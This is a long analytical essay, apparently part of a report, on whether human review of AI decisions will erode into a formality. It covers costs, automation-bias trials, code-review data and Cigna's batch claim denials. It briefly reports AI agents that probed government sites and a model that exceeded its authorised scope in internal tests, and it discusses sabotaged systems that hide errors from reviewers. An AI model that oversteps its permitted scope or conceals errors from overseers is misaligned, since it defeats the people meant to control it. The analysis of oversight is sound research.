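The first step of the argument concerns the price of a completed task. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and the price per token and the price per completed task can move in opposite directions. Suppose the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2. An older system answered a question in 2,000 tokens, which cost $0.02. A newer agent searches for documents, drafts an answer and revises it, using 200,000 tokens, which cost $0.40. If one run in five fails and the only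 cost of a failure is running the agent again, a completed task costs $0.50 on average. The price per token has fallen by 80 percent, but a completed task costs 25 times as much.

The newer agent may do a harder job. The example shows only that cheap tokens alone do not establish the first step, because the bill also depends on how many tokens a task uses and how often the agent succeeds. Failures can also take up people's time. If an employee on $40 an hour must spend 15 minutes repairing one task in ten, that adds $1.00 to the average task, twice what the software costs. The firm would then be paying for human participation even if no law required it.

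For the second step, however, the price of AI hardly matters. If the insurer paid $0.50 instead of $0.10 for AI to decide a claim, a ten-minute human review would still make up 93 percent of the spending. The review's share would fall to half only if AI cost as much as the reviewer, $6.67 a claim. Expensive agents may delay when firms automate a task, but once they do, human review is still likely to be the largest cost they could cut.

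The delay caused by human review can matter more than the reviewer's wages. A reviewer who takes ten minutes to check a claim makes the customer wait ten minutes, or until Monday if the claim arrives on a Friday night. This is an inconvenience for an insurer, but when software must respond within seconds, for example to a cyberattack, waiting for human approval could make the response too late to be useful.

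Part of AI's cost advantage comes from the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions for human workers, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. A government could narrow the gap by taxing AI or subsidising human work. In the insurer's case, though, a tax would have to raise the price of an AI decision more than sixtyfold to match the cost of one careful human review.

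Economists also disagree about how much AI will do. According to Catalini and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He expected the true figure to be below 0.53 percent, because many tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. People also have trouble judging how well AI has done these tasks. If Acemoglu is right, firms will automate less of this work, and human-in-the-loop requirements will face less pressure there. Catalini and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion. When success is hard to measure, AI's work can still look good by short-term measures, and firms may adopt it anyway.

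### The case that control is worth paying for

The most developed argument against this picture of steady erosion is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this does not require drastic measures. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

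They begin by distinguishing advances in AI methods from the applications developers build with them, and both from adoption, when organisations change how they work. Each happens on its own timescale, and adoption of earlier technologies was slow and uncertain. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give firms time to discover where unsupervised AI fails, and courts and regulators time to respond.

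Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they forecast that controlling AI will make up a growing share of what people do in their jobs. On this view, controlling AI is like operating a crane, where the machine supplies the strength and people are paid to direct it safely. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of labour's future role that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

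Firms also have a commercial reason to pay for control, because AI systems they cannot control make expensive mistakes. If control works, it may be the insurer's best investment, since errors cost it $10 a claim and the software costs $0.10. Eliminating the errors would save it a hundred times as much as getting the software free.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, the magazine Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. He has since withdrawn it. AI was widely adopted there without displacing the experts it was supposed to replace, but this is weaker evidence about human-in-the-loop requirements, because the hospital may have hired radiologists to read a growing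 number of scans or to do work that AI could not yet do. The case also fits the model of Catalini and colleagues, who expect firms to keep paying experts in health care, finance and defence, where failures are costly and someone has to pay for them.

Critics dispute several parts of the case. A newsletter essay, also titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also rejects the reasoning that AI's effects must be continuous with those of past technologies because they arrive gradually. The second objection has force, because slow adoption only gives people more time to prepare, and a requirement could still wear away over 30 years instead of three.

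A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, identifies a tension within the view. According to the post, Narayanan described in an interview a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. They would still be in charge, in that they could reject the AI's advice. But if they accepted it nearly every time because they could not judge it, they would be in charge in name only.

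A more basic problem for the safeguard claim is that people can control software without taking part in each decision. Suppose the insurer can hire engineers who test its software and lower the error rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Over a million claims, they would prevent a thousand errors and save $1 million. Three reviewers who glance at every claim would save about $80,000 after their wages. A firm that takes control seriously will therefore hire the engineers first. The engineers oversee the software from outside the loop, so they never see the individual claims it wrongly refuses.

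Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most future jobs will consist of controlling AI, laws that require a person to review each decision could still come under pressure. Their argument gives good reason to expect that firms will keep paying people to correct errors, but weaker reason to expect that firms will pay them to refuse or to take responsibility.

### Whether competition punishes caution

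The third step is that organisations that skip review gain an advantage over those that do not. This is most convincing when review is voluntary. If only one of two competing insurers pays $6.67 a claim for careful review, it must accept lower profits or raise its prices and lose customers. A binding rule imposes the same cost on both. Preventing this kind of race is one of the main reasons to make a safeguard compulsory. An insurer that wants to review claims carefully may even welcome the law, since it would no longer lose business by doing so.

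Competition then returns in two ways. First, firms outside the law's reach can undercut those within it, which is why Kulveit and colleagues put so much weight on international adoption. This is a greater threat to a software company that has foreign rivals than to a hospital whose patients live nearby. Second, a firm that breaks the rule undetected gains a larger advantage when its competitors obey it. Some organisations, such as courts and state unemployment agencies, have no competitors. They can still feel pressure to save money, but resisting it will not put them out of business.

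In 2026, AI developers offered evidence both for and against this argument. Their promises to pause cover building and releasing models, so they are not human-in-the-loop requirements, but they test whether a company will keep a costly safeguard while its rivals press ahead.

In February, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is close to the argument's third step, that a firm can maintain the safeguard only while it is ahead.

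OpenAI's conduct in September is evidence against this argument. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that the company had stopped training its newest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions delayed products in a fiercely competitive market, so competition evidently does not override every safety concern.

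OpenAI paused after failures of its own systems had exposed it to public and political scrutiny. In the terms of Catalini and colleagues, `ℓ` had risen, and a firm that expects to pay for the next failure will spend more to prevent it. The pause is therefore good evidence that visible harm can make caution worthwhile, but weaker evidence about harm spread thinly over many people who never learn why an application failed. OpenAI also remained free to decide when to resume.

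Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses between great powers. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. OpenAI's decision does not refute them, since it did not depend on anyone else stopping. The next collective step came on September 29, when six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. The accord may make caution less of a disadvantage by spreading it across competitors, but a company that falls behind could still abandon it, much as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

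### Evasion, repeal and the meaning of a stopgap

Even if the first three steps are correct, an incentive to escape a rule does not mean that the rule will disappear. Whether it does depends on what the insurer would lose by escaping it. The insurer can escape by breaking the rule or by complying in a way that defeats its purpose.

Suppose the law requires a human to review every claim, with a penalty of $500 per violation, the same as the civil penalty under California's SB 947. The AI now errs in 0.1 percent of cases. Dropping the review would save the insurer $0.19 a claim compared with the 20-second version. If inspectors catch more than about one violation in 2,600, the expected penalty is larger than the saving, so even a small penalty is enough to make the insurer keep reviewers signing off on claims.

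Getting the insurer to review carefully is much harder. The insurer saves about $6.17 a claim by spending 20 seconds rather than ten minutes, so inspectors would have to catch and penalise about one hurried review in 81. They would also have to prove that a review was hurried, and the signed form looks the same either way. If the law requires only that a person review the claim, a hurried review may not break it.

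This suggests that the argument is stronger against the fourth premise of the safeguard claim than against the third. Falling costs give firms a strong reason to make review shallow and a much weaker reason to campaign against the law. On a million claims, the hurried review costs the insurer about $190,000 a year, whereas careful review would cost $6.4 million. As long as the law accepts hurried review, the insurer has little to gain from repeal. A legislature that required careful review would protect people better, but it would also give the insurer a reason to spend millions on lobbying. A requirement that firms can meet with hurried review may therefore remain law for a long time.

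Reviewers may also take shortcuts. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace, on "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. A reviewer with a quota of claims to sign has a reason to do the same. The firm could then pay for ten minutes of human judgement and unknowingly receive another program's output.

The word "stopgap" also leaves open how long the protection lasts and how much good it does in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that limits on AI's influence may be important steps towards more robust solutions. A rule that made insurers review claims carefully for ten years would help everyone whose claim a reviewer rescued in that time. But a legislature that planned to replace the rule before it failed would need to know when the careful reviews had stopped, which the number of signed forms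 would not show.

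## Whether a human reviewer improves the machine's decisions

In the insurance example, reviewers caught some of the AI's errors and never spoiled a correct decision. Real reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right, so a reviewer makes a machine more accurate only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils. Let `a` be the share of decisions the machine gets right, `c` the share of its errors that she corrects, and `s` the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. Accuracy after review is then:

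`a + (1 − a) × c − a × s`

As an AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from reducing errors to adding them. If the insurer's AI errs on 1 percent of 10,000 claims, a reviewer who catches 30 percent of those errors corrects 30. She adds more errors than she corrects if she overturns more than about 1 in 330 of the 9,900 correct decisions. Once the AI errs on only 0.1 percent of claims, she corrects only 3 errors, and the limit falls to about 1 in 3,330.

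### What the laws assume about reviewers

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and doesn't rely on it too heavily. None defines the term precisely.

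Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk assessment tools to detain defendants whom the tools recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use its predictions better, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong predictions more.

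Some of this evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a judge who overrides a score has not necessarily made a mistake. The comparison between defendants with the same score is more informative. Green also describes an exception, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

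Green's second finding is that these policies make flawed algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any.

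A promise of human review also makes it easier to blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. This second finding rests on court rulings and public statements, and nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised a human reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly before they adopt it, but he does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

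### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Anchoring is a related effect in which people's own estimates shift towards the first answer they see, even if they don't adopt it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category in BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

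| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that overstated the danger. The experiment cannot distinguish automation bias from anchoring, because a radiologist who defers to the AI and one whose own judgement has shifted towards its suggestion both choose the same category.

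The suggestions were right for 70 percent of the 40 test mammograms. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right, moderately experienced ones 64 percent and very experienced ones 71 percent. On this rough calculation, only the most experienced group did as well as the suggestions. The radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

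*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, since the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment also never had the radiologists read without suggestions, so it does not show how they would have done alone.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, down from 63 percent without AI. Very experienced doctors did so in 63 percent of readings either way. Expertise can apparently protect doctors from some false alarms, but the study is small, with only three doctors at each level of experience.

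Doctors may find an AI's misses harder to correct than its false alarms, which at least direct them to a spot they can judge for themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

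### When people and AI together beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how people and AI perform together more generally. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

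| Performance of the combination | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

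People usually did better with AI's help, but adding a person usually didn't improve the results of an AI that was already better than the person. In one of the experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. The same experimenters also tested bird identification with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

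This matters for oversight requirements because more than 95 percent of the combinations gave the person the final decision after the AI's input, much as such a requirement does. Organisations also tend to automate decisions that the machine makes better, and adding a person did the most harm in those cases. But the results varied widely between experiments. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence on whether a better division of work would avoid the loss.

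Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative systems and found much the same pattern. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

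### Doctors and newer models

Medicine has produced the most informative recent trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, of the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

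Better design can recover some of that gain. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 physicians. The AI compared its diagnosis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so making doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's did not clearly help. The transcripts also suggested that the AI had anchored on the doctors' answers, despite instructions to assess each case independently.

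AI alone again scored highest, with 90 percent in the paper's summary and 87 percent in its results section. Its lead over the assisted doctors was not significant, and its score came from only 30 answers. This trial therefore gives no clear evidence that the doctors made the AI less accurate, and none that they improved it.

A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested how AI errors affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Use of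 the AI was voluntary, and about 70 percent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them the answer of a system built on Llama-4 Scout and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones, a loss that the higher average can obscure.

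Most of those 23 mistakes occurred when the sources seemed to support the AI. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The comparison was not randomised, so the questions where a source seemed to support the AI may have been harder in other ways too. Still, citations are meant to help people check the AI, and here they made its most convincing mistakes harder for physicians to reject.

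The published figures imply that the system correctly answered 87.5 percent of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The assisted physicians were correct less often, in 82.6 percent of all their decisions, though the two sets of questions were not identical.

There is some evidence that doctors don't automatically defer to AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, researchers could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who had not. The doctors had apparently not copied its assessments wholesale, which would have been one kind of automation bias. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught the chatbot's errors.

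### The case for removing the reviewer

If a machine makes better decisions alone than with a human reviewer, a law that requires the reviewer causes mistakes. In medicine, some of those mistakes will kill people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. If removing the reviewer prevented 1 percent of that harm, it would spare more than 5,000 people a year from death or permanent disability. On this view, a legislature that requires a doctor's review for reassurance should have to justify those deaths and disabilities as it would any others.

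The trials do not yet show that such a saving is available. They used written cases, which already contain the history and test results that a doctor would normally have to obtain. They also graded reasoning on a scale of points, so a five-point gap doesn't mean five more patients harmed in every hundred. But the trials do shift the burden of proof to anyone who defends a required reviewer on grounds of accuracy. That person needs evidence that the reviewer improves on the machine, not just that the machine improves the reviewer's work.

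The usual example is freestyle or "centaur" chess, in which people may use computers without restriction during a game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares these teams with chess programs that played by themselves between 2005 and 2008, and grades both with a stronger program released in 2013. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's preferred moves, 85 belonged to teams. However, the teams' average error per move was slightly higher. The evidence that human help improved play was mixed even in the years when it supposedly mattered most.

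According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person on a human-computer chess team mainly decided which program to follow when two programs disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this was no longer worth doing. Later, engines that worked on quite different principles made it useful to choose between programs again, but by then a program did the choosing.

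Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* that skill at playing chess with an engine was unrelated, or negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. If that holds in other fields, a professional licence is weak evidence that someone can supervise a machine that does the same job.

A dissenting forum post, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, suggests with low confidence that people still help by telling the engine which openings to analyse. Correspondence players have days for each move and may use computers. Game results can't easily settle the question, because very strong play tends to end in draws. The Spectator Australia notes that the main engine championship starts its games from unbalanced positions to avoid this. A direct test would set a current engine against the same engine with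 a human partner on equal hardware, but neither the post nor Marginal Revolution's article reports one. The case against human help is strong for choosing moves, mainly because engines are so much better than the best players, but it is weaker for preparation.

Chess is also unusually favourable to machines, because every game has an undisputed result and an engine can play millions of games to expose its weaknesses. A court can't rerun a criminal case to see whether a different sentence would have been better.

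### Purposes other than accuracy

The simplest defense of human review is that it has purposes besides accuracy, and that having a person who can refuse a decision or be held responsible for it could be worth some extra mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their 2024 conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers had measured, which did not include refusal or responsibility.

Supporters of this reply need to accept some risk to accuracy. A reviewer can refuse a decision or be responsible for it only if she has the power to change or stop it, and she can also use that power to overturn correct decisions. A legislature can reduce the damage by letting her block a decision without substituting her own, or by requiring a written reason for each override, but it cannot eliminate the risk if she is to have real responsibility.

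### Failures that averages hide

A second reply is that averages from small trials provide almost no evidence about rare, serious failures. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes a test of *n* cases without a serious failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. Everett and colleagues took their AI score from 30 answers. Even if all 30 had been flawless, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 flawless cases.

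A reviewer might not catch the machine's errors. In the mammography experiment, readers came to trust the machine after ten correct suggestions, then missed errors even though they occurred in almost a third of the later cases. A reviewer who has seen 9,999 correct decisions has even less reason to suspect the next one.

Reviewers who check decisions one at a time can miss correlated failures, in which many decisions go wrong for the same reason. If a faulty update makes the insurer's AI refuse every claim from one town, 50 reviewers may each see a few ordinary-looking refusals. Someone who reads the weekly totals is more likely to notice the pattern. The risk of correlated failures is therefore a good reason to have people oversee the whole system, but it does little to justify having a person review every decision.

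The most serious failures are those that are deliberately hidden, such as those of a sabotaged system. The closest experimental evidence comes from the trial with planted errors, in which even trained physicians did markedly worse. An effective saboteur would also make wrong answers look well supported, and the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were least able to resist wrong answers of that kind.

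Other AI systems may be better at finding such errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, the newest model in any of these trials, and planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The result suggests that AI can already help people find AI's mistakes, though the trial can't separate the effects of the ratings and the accuracy record, and it didn't test the three models without a physician.

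If AI became better than people at catching errors, the case for keeping human reviewers to catch rare failures would depend on whether they catch errors that machines miss. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in *AutoAnalysis* that models from different families may still make similar errors. A reviewer who catches only 5 percent of errors, all of which every model misses, adds more than one who catches half of all errors but none that the models would have missed. Whether real reviewers catch what models miss has to be tested, and the answer could change with each generation of models.

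### The claim to a human decision

The last reply is the strong version of the dignitary argument, that people may be entitled to a human decision regardless of its accuracy. Green describes two positions from the legal and philosophical literature. Aziz Huq doubts that the law should give people a general right to a human decision. Reuben Binns argues more narrowly that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context.

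The narrower position is more convincing. Whether a mammogram shows cancer doesn't depend on who reads it, and most patients presumably want the reader, human or machine, that is most likely to be right. A program can predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but that prediction doesn't settle how much mercy he deserves or what sentence would be just, and no later event will reveal the correct sentence. The argument that machines are more accurate is therefore weak where there is no agreed standard of accuracy.

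This claim holds even if AI becomes better than people at finding AI errors, because it doesn't depend on people being better at it. For the same reason, there would still be a need for someone to refuse a decision or answer for it. The argument from rare failures, however, holds only while people catch errors that machines miss.

The claim to a human decision is also limited, because it belongs to the person the decision affects. A patient who prefers the machine's diagnosis could waive it, but under a blanket requirement she would get a human reviewer anyway. The claim is also harder to satisfy than most requirements. A judge who adopts a program's recommendation after 20 seconds has not given the defendant a human decision, even if she would have chosen the same sentence after an hour's thought.

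## How human review becomes a formality

The doctors in those diagnostic trials could read every case. A reviewer at work has a queue, a manager and often other duties. Under those pressures, oversight can decline from effective to nominal in five steps while the rule stays the same:

1. The machine produces more output, and the number of reviewers doesn't grow as fast.
2. Reviewers spend less time on each case.
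3. Disagreeing with the machine costs a reviewer more than agreeing with it, so reviewers disagree less often.
4. Reviewers lose the skill to spot errors, because the machine now does the work that used to teach them.
5. The reviewer still signs, and so still takes the blame when a decision is wrong.

A workplace can skip some of these steps or go through them in another order. The evidence for them is uneven. The first step is easy to observe at software companies, which keep a record of every review, while the fourth is supported by a few measurements and a good deal of theory.

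### Output outgrows the reviewers

A programmer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it into the product. AI can write these changes much faster than people can read them, a problem that *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* calls the "validation burden".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. The average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

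The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The changes also became longer, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
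| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, the number of changes that drew a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

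He and colleagues don't describe any law requiring a person to review each change, and late in the study the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically. A company bound by a human-in-the-loop requirement could not do that openly. Under the same pressure, its reviewers would probably have approved more changes silently, and its records would have shown full compliance.

The effect on quality was less clear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also did not simply approve AI-written changes. After adjustment for size, these changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging than other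 changes by the same developer in the same month.

These results are evidence against the idea that less human review quickly makes software worse. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews had caught little. Any damage could also be slow to appear. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts and early fixes misses many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The results also come from one company with unusually favourable conditions, so they are a poor guide to how common the pattern is.

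Wider surveys of code review have reached different results, partly because they count differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people and AI together closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project, so that a few huge projects would not dominate the result, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip review seemed to decide based on risk, merging 69 percent of agent-written test changes without review but only 25 percent of agent-written bug fixes.

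*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The decline was clearest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, but later reviewed less than 30 percent, or 40 percent in a fixed set of active projects. Human review therefore seems to decline most where automation is heaviest, while changes by ordinary users of AI tools still get much the same scrutiny as before.

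### Three hundred thousand denials in a hundred hours

Human review can become a formality even when the law requires it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending ten minutes on each would have required about 145 doctors working full time for the two months.

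Cigna's PXDX software (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it, and flags any mismatch for denial. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The system is more than a decade old and is only a lookup table, so human review can become a formality even without modern AI.

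Before PXDX, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For a cheap test, it cost Cigna less to pay the claim. The review requirement had therefore protected patients by making denials expensive, an effect that legislators may never have intended. Batch signing removed that protection and left the requirement in place. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although an internal presentation acknowledged that this would create a "negative customer experience".

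Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they never denied anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that patients could appeal.

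Some of this defence may be right. A mismatch with the list could often be a sound reason to refuse payment, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims PXDX approved. The speed is good evidence that the review was nominal, but not that most of the denials were wrong. Cigna was wrong to deny at least one claim, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency, though he could hardly have had one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

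Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

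By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a filing by both sides, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A parallel case about PXDX is under way in Connecticut. On October 30 the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the suit began, so Cigna's patients may not learn until then whether a 1.2-second review satisfies the law.

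### Why agreeing is easier

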